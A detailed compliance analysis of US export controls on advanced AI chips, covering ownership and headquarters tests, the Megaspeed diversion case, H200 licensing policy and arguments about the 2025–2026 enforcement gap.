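A group that has moved its head office from Shenzhen to Singapore is harder to classify. If its senior executives work in Singapore and it has no Chinese parent company, the test as worded doesn't cover it, even if most of its engineers are still in Shenzhen. If the executives stay in Shenzhen and the board flies to Singapore four times a year, the headquarters probably hasn't moved. Work permits, office leases and the names of the people who approve large purchases help a seller check where the group is run. A move completed a few weeks before the order deserves closer scrutiny.

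A joint venture may have no single parent. Suppose a Japanese power company and a Chinese cloud company each own half of a data center in Osaka. BIS's phrase "ultimate parent company" is singular and does not fit this arrangement well. Under the merger-notification rules both owners would be ultimate parents, and a cautious seller would treat them that way and apply for a license. If the Japanese company instead owns 70% and the Chinese company 30%, the Japanese company is normally the parent, but the shareholders' agreement might let the Chinese company appoint most of the directors. The seller therefore needs to see the agreement as well as the ownership percentages.

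A minority stake of 20 percent, for example, doesn't by itself make a Chinese shareholder the buyer's parent. But the shareholder could also have a veto over the budget or the right to choose the chief executive, and a large loan to the buyer might give it more influence than its shares do. The seller should also ask whether the shareholder will use the chips, because a server can be "for" a Chinese company that neither owns the buyer nor takes delivery.

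In an investment fund, different parties usually supply the money and hold control. Suppose a Chinese state investor supplies 70 percent of a fund's capital as a limited partner, while a Singapore firm manages the fund as general partner. Limited partners ordinarily have no say in how the fund votes its shares, so control runs through the general partner to whoever owns it. But a large investor may have negotiated a seat on the investment committee or a side agreement with the manager. If the fund refuses to name its investors, as funds often do, a seller can ask for written confirmation that no investor from Country Group D:5 or Macau has such a seat or agreement.

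Sometimes the ownership chain ends with a person. The test refers to an "ultimate parent company", so a Chinese citizen who personally owns a Japanese company does not seem to count as one. The Japanese company is then at the top of the chain, and the result depends on where it has its headquarters, which could be Beijing if the owner runs it from there. The Japanese company is no longer at the top if the owner is a nominee holding the shares for a Chinese company.

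A seller can't apply the headquarters test if a reseller won't name the end user. For License Exception Notified Advanced Computing, BIS allowed only one ultimate consignee and one end user on each notification and barred distributors from being a party to it. Sellers could sensibly follow the same practice in ordinary sales by refusing to ship until they know who will use the servers. If a distributor buys for stock, the contract should require it to identify each later customer. The distributor also has to run its own check, because its resale may need a license too.

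However, naming an end user does not prove who will receive the hardware. Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers* reports that prosecutors accused two defendants of deceiving the server makers Dell and Super Micro about who would receive servers bought in 2024. Prosecutors allege the defendants falsely promised not to transfer the servers to unauthorized third parties.

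### How the test differs from the 50 percent rule

Compliance staff can easily confuse the headquarters test with a separate BIS ownership rule, the Affiliates Rule of September 2025. That rule extends the restrictions on companies on the Entity List, and on certain other government lists, to any foreign company in which they directly or indirectly own 50 percent or more. If a company has several listed owners, their stakes are added together.

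The Affiliates Rule is not in force. BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce. Unless BIS extends the suspension again, the rule will take effect again in January, so a seller with deliveries scheduled for 2027 should already be collecting ownership percentages.

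The two tests can give opposite answers for the same buyer. In these examples the buyer is in Japan, and "listed" means on the Entity List:

| Owners of the buyer | Headquarters test | 50 percent rule, if in force |
|---|---|---|
| An unlisted Shanghai company owns 100% | Met | Not met |
| A listed company headquartered in Dubai owns 100% | Not met | Met |
| Two listed Shanghai companies own 25% each, and a Japanese company owns 50% | Probably not met | Met |
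| A listed Shanghai company owns 30% and appoints most of the directors | Probably met | Not met |

The 50 percent rule depends on who a customer's owners are and how much they own, whereas the headquarters test depends on where its ultimate parent is based. The headquarters test has no percentage threshold, so a 49 percent Chinese stake is not automatically safe. It covers only advanced computing items, while Entity List restrictions can cover everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary office equipment.

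During the suspension, a seller should still be wary of a buyer with a listed owner. BIS has long treated such a connection as a reason for caution, because the buyer may pass the goods to its owner.

### Collecting the evidence

A seller should draw the ownership chart from documents, preferably ones that it obtains independently of the customer. For each company in the chain, the useful ones are:

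- An extract from the corporate registry and, if the registry doesn't show shareholders, a certified copy of the shareholder register.
- The latest audited accounts. International accounting standards require a company to name its parent and its ultimate controlling party.
- Any shareholders' agreement, joint-venture agreement or fund document that separates votes from ownership.
- Evidence of where the senior executives work.

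The seller also needs the data center's address and proof that the buyer owns or leases space there. If the sale may need a license, the seller can save time by also asking about the buyer's own customers. The licensing policy that BIS published in the Federal Register in January 2026 requires applicants to list remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, any of eight places, including China, Macau and Russia.

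#### Certifications and contract terms

An officer of the buyer should sign a statement naming the headquarters and ultimate parent of both the buyer and the end user. The seller can check these names, which makes the statement more useful than a simple denial of any Chinese parent. The officer should also disclose any nominee arrangements and any ownership or control by persons in Country Group D:5 or Macau.

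For years, sellers could rely heavily on such statements. Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, in a supplement to part 732 of the EAR, exporters had no general duty to verify what a customer told them unless there were red flags. BIS has required more due diligence for AI chips since November 2026. Exporters, data centers and foreign foundries have to look for even minority stakes held by owners in Country Group D:5 or Macau, although such stakes don't trigger the headquarters test by themselves. A signed form without supporting evidence is unlikely to be enough.

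The contract should require the buyer to give notice before its ownership, headquarters or end user changes, and should let the seller suspend deliveries and support while it investigates. It should also forbid resale without consent and give the seller the right to inspect the servers and check their serial numbers, because the seller otherwise has no reliable way to find out whether the chips are still where it sent them. Delivery dates should depend on export clearance, so that the seller doesn't breach the contract by waiting for it.

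#### Red flags

BIS's general list of red flags includes a buyer with little business background, an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business, and a freight forwarder as the final destination. Another is a customer who turns down routine installation or maintenance, which is especially odd for AI servers because they are expensive and hard to keep running.

In May 2025 BIS added red flags and recommended checks specifically for AI chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* notes. One red flag is a data center that can't confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips it is buying.

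It is easy to calculate whether a buyer has enough power for the servers it orders. Nvidia's own server with eight H200 chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 servers need about 10 megawatts before cooling. If a buyer orders that many but its lease provides only 2 megawatts, it can run about 200 of them and should be able to explain where the other 800 are going.

#### Changes of ownership

The seller should repeat the ownership check before each shipment, since a buyer that passed in March may have a Chinese parent by September. If a Chinese group buys a Japanese data-center company halfway through a delivery schedule, the remaining servers need a license. The sale of shares does not move the servers already delivered or obviously change their end user, but it may change who uses them. The new owner should seek advice before moving them or renting them out.

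EAR recordkeeping rules generally require companies to keep export records for five years. The ownership file should show the date of each check and who made the decision, because an investigator will later want to know what the seller knew when the goods shipped.

#### When the answer stays uncertain

If the documents conflict or don't identify the ultimate parent, the seller should hold the shipment and ask the buyer for the missing document. An investigator in the parent's home country can sometimes find information that a registry search misses. Some buyers have a legitimate reason to keep their owners confidential, but the seller cannot ship on that basis, particularly if BIS can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge.

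When the facts are clear but their legal effect isn't, as with a 50–50 joint venture, the seller can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. BIS suggested this in its 2023 FAQs to a company that could not tell whether its research facility fell within a definition. If the buyer wants the servers soon, a license application is often more practical, because the seller can raise the ownership question and request permission at the same time. The seller has to disclose the doubt in the application. If the buyer refuses to supply the facts, the seller has nothing reliable to put in an application and should turn down the order.

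### An ownership chart from buyer to top company

In this invented example, a dealer in Taiwan wants to ship H200 servers to Naniwa Compute, a data-center company in Osaka.

| Company | Owners | What the dealer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Naniwa Compute, Osaka | Merlion Cloud 60%, a Japanese utility 40% | Shareholder register and shareholders' agreement |
| Merlion Cloud, Singapore | Lotus Holdings 60%, employees 40% | Singapore registry extract |
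| Lotus Holdings, Cayman Islands | Public shareholders, with the founder holding 55% of the votes | Annual report, which gives principal executive offices in Hangzhou |

Lotus's economic interest in Naniwa is 36% (60% × 60%), less than the Japanese utility's 40%. A dealer who looked only for the largest economic interest would conclude that Naniwa was Japanese-owned and ship without a license.

Lotus controls Merlion, and Merlion controls Naniwa. The shareholders' agreement gives the utility no special rights that would change this. The founder controls Lotus but is a person, so Lotus is the ultimate parent company. Lotus's executives work in Hangzhou, so the sale needs a license even though no company in the chain is incorporated in China.

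If Lotus reduced its stake in Merlion to 45 percent and the employees held the other 55 percent, Merlion might become the ultimate parent, with its headquarters in Singapore. The dealer would first have to find out whether the employees vote independently, since they might have signed their votes over to Lotus when they received the shares.

### Law-firm advice and the November rule

After the May 2026 guidance, law firms mostly advised sellers to add ownership to checks that had focused on destination. Holland & Knight (2026) told exporters and resellers to investigate the corporate structure and headquarters of end users as well as direct customers. Greenberg Traurig recommended identifying the parent before shipment and reviewing distributor relationships and customer onboarding procedures. In *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*,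 Crowell & Moring called for rigorous diligence on end users, including their ultimate beneficial owners.

By October, some of the advice also covered data centers' own customers. In *Data Center Security* (2026), an alert for developers of US data centers, WilmerHale recommended using BIS's red flags for AI chips to check the identity and intended use of tenants and cloud customers. It also advised developers to find out who ultimately owns or controls the vendors of their power, cooling and network equipment, mainly because of the risk of sabotage and espionage.

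The November rule, published three weeks later, made parts of this advice incomplete. Establishing that a Malaysian customer has no Chinese parent, for example, is no longer enough to ship without a license. Tenant checks like those WilmerHale recommended can now determine whether the operator of a data center abroad needs a license. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* advises companies throughout the supply chain to review and update their compliance procedures.

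The exclusion for American companies gives buyers a new reason to present themselves as American. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, relays a CBS News report that Nvidia was selling advanced chips to companies that appeared to be US-owned but were under Chinese control. A Delaware certificate of incorporation would not reveal that control, so sellers should trace the ownership of an American buyer in Malaysia as carefully as that of any other buyer.

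### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, is the best-known test of how much an ownership check can reveal. It began as part of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company. According to Thairath Online, 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary in 2023 to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le. In November 2023, the month the headquarters test took effect, Huang Le Ltd. sold Megaspeed to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who became its chief executive.

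Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to the same account's analysis of Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. More than half of the chips were from the Blackwell series, which includes the B200.

A seller checking the headquarters of the top company would have had a different answer at each stage:

| Top company on paper | Result of the check |
|---|---|
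| 7Road | Chinese parent, but the headquarters test was not yet in force |
| Huang Le Ltd., British Virgin Islands | Depends on where its managers worked |
| Singapore shell company owned by Tan | No Chinese parent, unless other evidence showed Chinese control |

By the time the test applied, Megaspeed might have passed on registry documents alone, but its history gave a seller more reason to hesitate. Once a subsidiary of a Chinese group, it had changed hands twice within a year, ended up under a shell company and placed enormous orders. The obvious questions were who was paying for the chips and whether anyone at 7Road still had influence over the business. In The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, the former Biden administration official Aaron Bartnick said that Megaspeed raised "many red flags", including its ownership claims, that should have made Nvidia's executives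 question the sales.

Other warning signs had nothing to do with ownership. An October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a press investigation that described near-empty offices in Singapore and Malaysia, a Malaysian data center where US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes, and chips routed through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* adds that US officials noticed a mismatch between the number of chips Megaspeed had imported and the capacity of its disclosed data centers. At the H200 server's power consumption, 136,000 chips would need about 170 megawatts before cooling.

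Nvidia disputed the suspicions in October 2025, in a statement that Newsio reproduces from CNBC. It said its own inquiry had found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its products, and that staff who visited several Megaspeed sites that week had confirmed the company was running "a small commercial cloud", as US rules allowed. A small cloud is hard to reconcile with $4.6 billion of imports. A site visit can show that some servers are running, but the visitors would have to count the chips to account for all 136,000.

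The US investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024 and included an in-person check at the company in Singapore in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation and that, according to the US government, Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

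Megaspeed says it cooperated with the inspections and takes export controls seriously. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could show whether chips are missing, but not, by itself, who controls the company or which customers have been using the chips.

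The allegations against Megaspeed raise several possible problems, and a headquarters check addresses only one. If a Chinese company secretly controlled Megaspeed, a thorough check might have uncovered it, and the sales after November 2023 would have needed licenses. If Megaspeed was truly Singaporean but sent chips on to China, the check would have correctly found no Chinese parent and missed the diversion. If it kept the chips in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese customers, the rental itself fell outside the EAR under the position BIS held until November 2026.

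*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. The rule would require a seller to get a license to ship the same chips to Megaspeed in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, even if Tan's ownership were exactly as documented.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department also added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, alleging that it had diverted advanced chips to China. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore is continuing its own investigation. A name search will now flag Megaspeed itself, but it may miss a subsidiary with a different name. If the 50 percent rule returns in January, it should extend the Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half-owned by Megaspeed,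 and sellers will need ownership records to find those companies.

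## Applying for a license

When a buyer meets the headquarters test and no license exception fits, the seller has to apply to BIS for a license. BIS will probably refuse, because it reviews nearly all such applications under a presumption of denial. In January 2026 it relaxed this policy for Nvidia H200s and comparable or weaker chips, but only for shipments from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a site in Shanghai than for its subsidiary in Johor.

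### Where the presumption of denial comes from

The 2023 rule that introduced the headquarters test also set the presumptions for license applications. According to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, BIS presumed approval for shipments to countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, but presumed denial if the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. A Vietnamese company in Hanoi could therefore expect a license for servers that BIS would refuse to a Chinese company's subsidiary in the same city.

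The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated the presumption of denial in January 2026, in § 742.6(b)(10)(iii)(A)(1). Under that paragraph, BIS reviews certain exports to users in China and Macau case by case, without presuming approval or denial. The presumption of denial applies to "all other applications" to ship to Country Group D:5 or Macau, or to a company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there.

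Under the conflict clause at the end of the paragraph, "this licensing policy and its requirements" apply if an application meets the criteria of more than one licensing policy. In the eCFR text of June 2026, another paragraph of the same section presumed approval for shipments to a list of close US partners, including Japan. An application to supply a Chinese-owned company in Osaka therefore fell under both policies, and under the clause, the presumption of denial applied.

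The November 2026 rule probably did not change the presumption of denial. BIS announced no change to it in the rule's summary, and Morrison Foerster lists none among the main changes. BIS was rescinding what the AI Diffusion Rule had introduced, but the presumption predates that rule and its current wording was adopted later. BIS did announce case-by-case review for licenses under § 744.24, the new control on data centers that rent out computing power. If a buyer under that section also meets the headquarters test, the presumption of denial appears to apply under the conflict clause.

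Sellers should still read § 742.6(b)(10) as amended and § 744.23(d). The latter has its own review standards and matters more if the headquarters test for ".a" items is back in § 744.23. That change would probably not make approval much easier, because the case-by-case review BIS added to § 744.23(d) for AI chips in January covers only applications that already qualify for it under § 742.6.

The policy for buyers without a Chinese parent is less clear. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS was to presume approval for most countries until each had received 790 million TPP over three years, or just under 50,000 H200s, and then refuse further applications. The rule's rescission should have ended those allocations. In its summary of the November rule, BIS does not say how it will review an application from a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia, which now needs a license because of its location.

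### The case-by-case policy for the H200

To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth figure measures how fast data moves between the processor and its memory, which often limits how quickly a chip can run a large AI model. The manufacturers' figures give these results:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible? |
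|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The applicant must also supply the certifications in paragraph (dd) of supplement no. 2 to part 748. Besides a list of remote users in certain countries, BIS requires the applicant to:

- Report how many of the chips have gone to US customers, and show that the exports will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from chips for US users.
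- Keep total exports of the chip to China and Macau within 50 percent of the amount shipped to US customers since its launch.
- Confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and that no Entity List company will have remote access to them.
- Describe the buyer's physical security and how it screens its own customers.
- If the buyer rents out computing power, verify that it will not pass model weights trained on the chips to users the application did not disclose, unless BIS authorizes it.
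- Have an independent US laboratory check every shipment before it leaves.

The 50 percent cap limits the number of chips shipped to China and Macau to half the number shipped to US customers. If US customers have received 300,000 H200s, China and Macau can receive 150,000 between them, a third of the combined total. This is tighter than the description in Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and Yang and Shah's *BIS's New 2026 License Review Process for AI Chips* (2026), which both say the cap ensures that at least half of the supply serves the US market. The cap also stops a manufacturer from designing a chip only for China, since a chip with no US sales has an allowance of zero.

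The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, have no Chinese parent and hold no financial stake in any party to the sale. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that the laboratory can test a representative sample it selects from the batch rather than every chip. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and its clients then lose access to case-by-case review until they name another laboratory.

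#### The 25 percent tariff

The testing requirement also exposes many of these chips to a tariff. The United States began charging 25 percent on imports of certain advanced chips on the day the licensing policy took effect. Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, so a seller has to bring them into the United States for testing before exporting them to China. *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the tariff would presumably apply to those imports. On a server with a customs value of $300,000, it would be $75,000.

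Chips imported for US data centers, research and several other domestic uses are exempt from the tariff. Morgan Lewis reports that the president linked the tariff to his earlier plan to allow H200 sales to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The tariff's performance limits are similar but not identical to those in the licensing policy, so a seller has to check each set separately.

Even a shipment licensed by BIS may not reach its buyer. The Chinese government reportedly told several companies that it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as for research institutions. Flanagan and colleagues warn that if this continues, Chinese regulators could block many licensed exports.

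### An order for Shanghai and an order for Johor

Suppose a cloud company headquartered in Shanghai wants H200 servers for its own site in the city and for a subsidiary in Johor. The review policy depends on the chip, where it starts its journey and where it is going:

| Shipment | Review policy |
|---|---|
| H200s from the United States to Shanghai | Case by case, with the certifications |
| H200s from Taiwan to Shanghai | Presumption of denial |
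| B200s from the United States to Shanghai | Presumption of denial |
| H200s from the United States or Taiwan to Johor | Presumption of denial |
| H200s already in Shanghai, sent on to Johor | Presumption of denial |

The wording supports the harsher result for Johor. Case-by-case review is for exports "destined to end-users located in China or Macau", and the subsidiary is in Malaysia. Part 748 defines the end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item. The company might argue that its engineers in Shanghai will be the real users because they will work on the servers remotely, but they would not receive anything. The Johor order therefore falls under "all other applications" for exports to a company with a Chinese parent.

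The January rule's regulatory text applies the presumption of denial only to applications that do not qualify for case-by-case review, so the Shanghai company's order can still qualify for that review. The preamble is less clear, because BIS says there that the presumption applies to Chinese-headquartered companies, "including" those outside China, and that "this licensing policy" prevails over others. Read literally, that would cover the Shanghai company too and leave case-by-case review mainly for foreign companies' sites in China. Elsewhere in the preamble, BIS describes the presumption as covering Chinese-headquartered companies' operations outside Country Group D:5 and Macau.

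Lawyers read the policy the same way. Morgan Lewis gives the example of a customer in Singapore with a Chinese parent and says BIS would still deny a license to export an eligible chip to it. That slightly overstates the rule, since an applicant can try to overcome the presumption of denial. Flanagan and colleagues say the presumption will continue to apply "in most circumstances". They wrote before the May 2026 guidance and placed the headquarters test in § 744.23, whereas BIS later cited § 742.6. They still reached the same conclusion about how BIS would review an application.

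It is odd to make chips harder to get in Malaysia than in China, where US officials have far less chance of inspecting them. Morgan Lewis says the difference is meant to stop Chinese companies from routing orders through subsidiaries. This explanation fits the purpose of the 2023 headquarters test but is less convincing when a company openly applies to supply its Johor subsidiary from the United States. The same laboratory could test those servers, and the government could collect the same tariff.

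### License exceptions

A seller that can use a license exception avoids the presumption of denial altogether. For buyers that meet the headquarters test, § 740.2(a)(9)(ii) limits the choice, as BIS made clear in April 2024. The older exceptions on the list are narrow:

| Exception | What it allows | Main limit for a buyer with a Chinese parent |
|---|---|---|
| Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) | Sales of some chips after notice to BIS | Excludes 3A090.a chips designed or marketed for data centers |
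| Servicing and Replacement of Parts and Equipment (RPL) | One-for-one replacement of parts | The original equipment must have been exported lawfully |
| Temporary Imports, Exports, Reexports, and Transfers (TMP) | Certain temporary shipments | The items normally have to come back within a year |
| Governments (GOV) | Certain shipments for the US government | Does not cover the buyer's own commercial use |
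| Technology and Software Unrestricted (TSU) | Operating software and bug fixes | Does not cover chips or servers |

License Exception NAC is the only one that could cover an ordinary sale of new chips. A seller could use it to supply Nvidia L40s to a Chinese-owned company in Osaka, but not the smaller L4, which is a 3A090.a item.

The seller must notify BIS of the chip's TPP, the parties, and the shipment's volume and value, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls* (2024). Kelley Drye's *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements* warns sellers not to expect routine authorization when the 25-day notice period ends, because BIS reviews each notification for national security concerns.

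If BIS doesn't respond, *Navigating the New Export Maze* (Morgan Lewis, 2024) advises the seller to check STELA, BIS's online tracking system, before shipping. BIS declined to publish a list of eligible chips because eligibility also depends on the user, the use and the volume. For some encryption items, the seller must also meet the conditions of License Exception ENC.

Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024) reports that BIS added a companion exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), in April 2024. ACA requires no advance notice, but BIS kept the notification procedure for exports and reexports to buyers that meet the headquarters test.

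The AI Diffusion Rule added three more exceptions, none of them open to buyers with Chinese parent companies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes them as part of a plan to supply countries and companies that accepted security conditions. One of the three, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, survived the rescission. The other two covered companies based in countries that are close US partners and small quantities of computing power. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed "a number of" exceptions in November 2026, and these two are the obvious candidates.

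NAC, RPL and the other exceptions in the table existed before the AI Diffusion Rule, so the rescission gave BIS no reason to abolish them. However, BIS rewrote the list in § 740.2(a)(9)(ii) as part of that rule and amended part 740 again in November. Before relying on an exception, a seller should confirm that it is still on the list and that it covers the new license requirement for destinations such as Malaysia.

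### Filing the application

Part 748 of the EAR governs applications, which companies submit through BIS's online system, SNAP-R. For an export from the United States, the applicant must be in the United States. A Taiwanese dealer shipping from Taiwan can apply for a reexport license itself.

The application identifies the purchaser, any intermediaries, the ultimate consignee and the end user, and gives the item's ECCN, quantity, value and intended use. For a buyer that meets the headquarters test, the dealer should attach the ownership chart and name the ultimate parent. BIS estimates that the form takes 29.7 minutes to complete, which is unlikely to include the time needed to collect this evidence.

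An applicant under the H200 policy can file before the laboratory finishes its work if the applicant commits to submitting the certification before export. If the application includes neither the certification nor that commitment, BIS applies the presumption of denial.

BIS normally consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Under a 1995 executive order, the agencies have 30 days to make recommendations, and the government should decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days. Time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions does not count. BIS can also return an application without action if the application is incomplete or the sale needs no license.

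Before denying an application, BIS sends the applicant a letter explaining its reasons, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. The applicant can appeal a final denial within BIS. A license covers only the parties, items and uses it describes, and BIS can attach conditions such as regular reports or inspections.

### Trying to overcome the presumption

BIS has not published a test for overcoming the presumption of denial. The H200 certifications are the best guide to what reassures it, so an applicant for the Johor subsidiary could offer the same laboratory tests, security measures and list of remote users. The applicant could also propose conditions suited to a site abroad, such as regular serial-number checks, unannounced inspections and logs showing who uses the servers.

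These offers deal with the risk that someone will move the chips or give a military user access to them. They do not address the purpose of the headquarters test, because the Chinese parent could still train AI models on the chips. An applicant would have a stronger case if the subsidiary used the servers only for a local service, such as payment processing for Malaysian shops, and the Chinese parent had no access. Even then, the January rule does not entitle the applicant to case-by-case review.

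A seller might also argue that the buyer could get an equivalent chip elsewhere. Section 744.23(d)(3)(ii) provides for case-by-case review when a foreign-made item outside that section's license requirements performs the same function. This could matter if the headquarters test is back in § 744.23. But the seller would have to show that the alternative performs the same function, and BIS could answer that the conflict clause in § 742.6 still requires a presumption of denial.

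### Approvals, refusals and waiting times

Public figures don't show how often BIS approves AI chips for Chinese-owned companies outside China, or how long it takes to decide. US law generally keeps information about individual license applications confidential. BIS expected its January policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year for sales to China and Macau, because companies are more likely to apply when BIS does not start from a presumption of refusal. That forecast doesn't cover approvals.

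*America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, cites an August 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council in which many US companies reported long waits for licenses to sell to China. Of the companies affected, 82 percent said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. The survey covered many kinds of goods and came from a business group that wants faster licensing, so it is weak evidence of how long an H200 application would take.

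Delays can also hold up a buyer's financing. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) reports that lenders increasingly want data-center companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to prove they hold US export licenses before drawing on loans to buy advanced chips. Such a buyer cannot use the loan to pay a deposit while BIS reviews the application, so the seller should settle who pays for a delay or refusal before reserving any chips.

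## Reviewing past sales and chips already installed

BIS does not issue licenses for shipments that have already happened, so a dealer that sent AI servers to a Chinese-owned company in Johor in the summer of 2025 can't get one now. The dealer has to work out whether the sale was a violation and, if so, whether to report it. The EAR also restrict what anyone, including the company in Johor, may do with goods they know were exported unlawfully.

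Both problems depend on what the law required between 13 May 2025, when BIS announced the non-enforcement policy, and 31 May 2026, when it published the guidance.

### Was there a gap?

BIS maintains that the headquarters test has applied continuously since November 2023. On this view, a policy of not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule could suspend only what that rule had added. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* broadly agrees, reading the May 2025 announcement as a return to the 2023 test. Greenberg Traurig also says the older requirements never changed, but adds that "industry-wide confusion" may have led sellers to break them by accident.

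A 2026 policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, argues that the guidance the administration issued when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule was less effective because it wasn't binding. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) suggests that an "18-month enforcement gap" may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Trump officials dispute that any gap existed. Any gap would have been shorter than 18 months, since the May 2026 guidance came just over a year after the press release.

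The two sides are partly talking about different things, the law and its enforcement. The EAR required a license for the Johor sale throughout that year, but BIS left a gap in what it said it would enforce, since the press release made no exception for Chinese-owned buyers.

If the non-enforcement policy put sellers back under the 2023 test, as BIS's account implies, that test's condition that the seller know whom the chips were for should apply too. But BIS places the requirement in § 742.6, which has no such condition. A seller deceived about its customer's parent could also fairly object, then, that BIS is enforcing the 2023 test without the knowledge condition that protected sellers.

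### The Government Accountability Office's decision

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the GAO in November 2025 whether the press release was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO before it can take effect, which gives Congress a chance to vote it down. BIS had not sent the press release to Congress or the GAO.

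The Commerce Department replied that the press release was only a first step toward rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, and that BIS was telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO agreed that the rescission was unfinished and so not yet open to review. It rejected the enforcement argument because BIS had given its officials a definite instruction that applied to everyone, and no further steps were pending.

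Commerce also cited an earlier decision in which the GAO found that a Justice Department memo on prosecuting illegal border crossings was exempt from the Act. The GAO answered that the memo did not change anyone's legal duties, whereas BIS had in practice suspended the requirements of an entire regulation. The GAO also pointed to Commerce's statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". Warren later had the GAO's decision on BIS printed in the Congressional Record.

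Under the GAO's reasoning, the policy could not take effect until BIS submitted it, and the AI Diffusion Rule was still law. Pillsbury concluded that companies had no legally valid exemption from the rule and advised them to keep checking their sales against it. Rosenbaum and Levitt expected little practical effect because the GAO can't force BIS to enforce anything. Baker McKenzie called BIS's failure to submit the policy a procedural irregularity that changed nothing for exporters following the older rules.

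Both sides could use the decision in a dispute over a 2025 sale. BIS could cite it as confirmation that the license requirement remained law. The seller could point out that the GAO, like the seller, had read the press release as a "categorical" policy that applied to all parties the AI Diffusion Rule covered. BIS did not spell out an exception for Chinese-owned buyers until 19 days later.

The formal rescission in November 2026 probably doesn't help the seller. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed a prosecution for breaking a wartime price regulation that the government had since revoked.

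### Pleading reliance or lack of fair notice

Pillsbury thinks companies could arguably claim that they relied on the press release. The argument is strongest in a criminal case, where prosecutors must prove that the seller acted willfully, which generally means it knew its conduct was unlawful. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court also held that a company could defend itself by showing that an agency's regulations had misled it about what the law required.

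A civil case is harder for the seller to defend, especially if BIS does not have to prove knowledge. US courts rarely hold the government to an official's mistaken statement, so the seller would do better to argue that it lacked fair notice. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside broadcasting penalties because the regulator had tightened its policy and applied it to earlier programs. A chip seller could argue that BIS did the same in May 2026.

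BIS would answer that it had not tightened any requirements. The headquarters test had been public since 2023, the text of the EAR required a license for the sale, and the press release came with warnings about Chinese companies training AI models on US chips. Since the seller can't claim that the regulation was unclear, its reply has to address the scope of BIS's promise.

The date of the shipment makes a large difference:

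| ".a" chips shipped to a Chinese-owned buyer | What BIS had published | Seller's argument |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 to 14 January 2026 | An unqualified promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Reasonable |
| 15 January to 30 May 2026 | The same promise, and a licensing policy for Chinese-owned buyers outside China | Weaker |
| 31 May to 18 November 2026 | Guidance saying that the requirement applied | Very weak |

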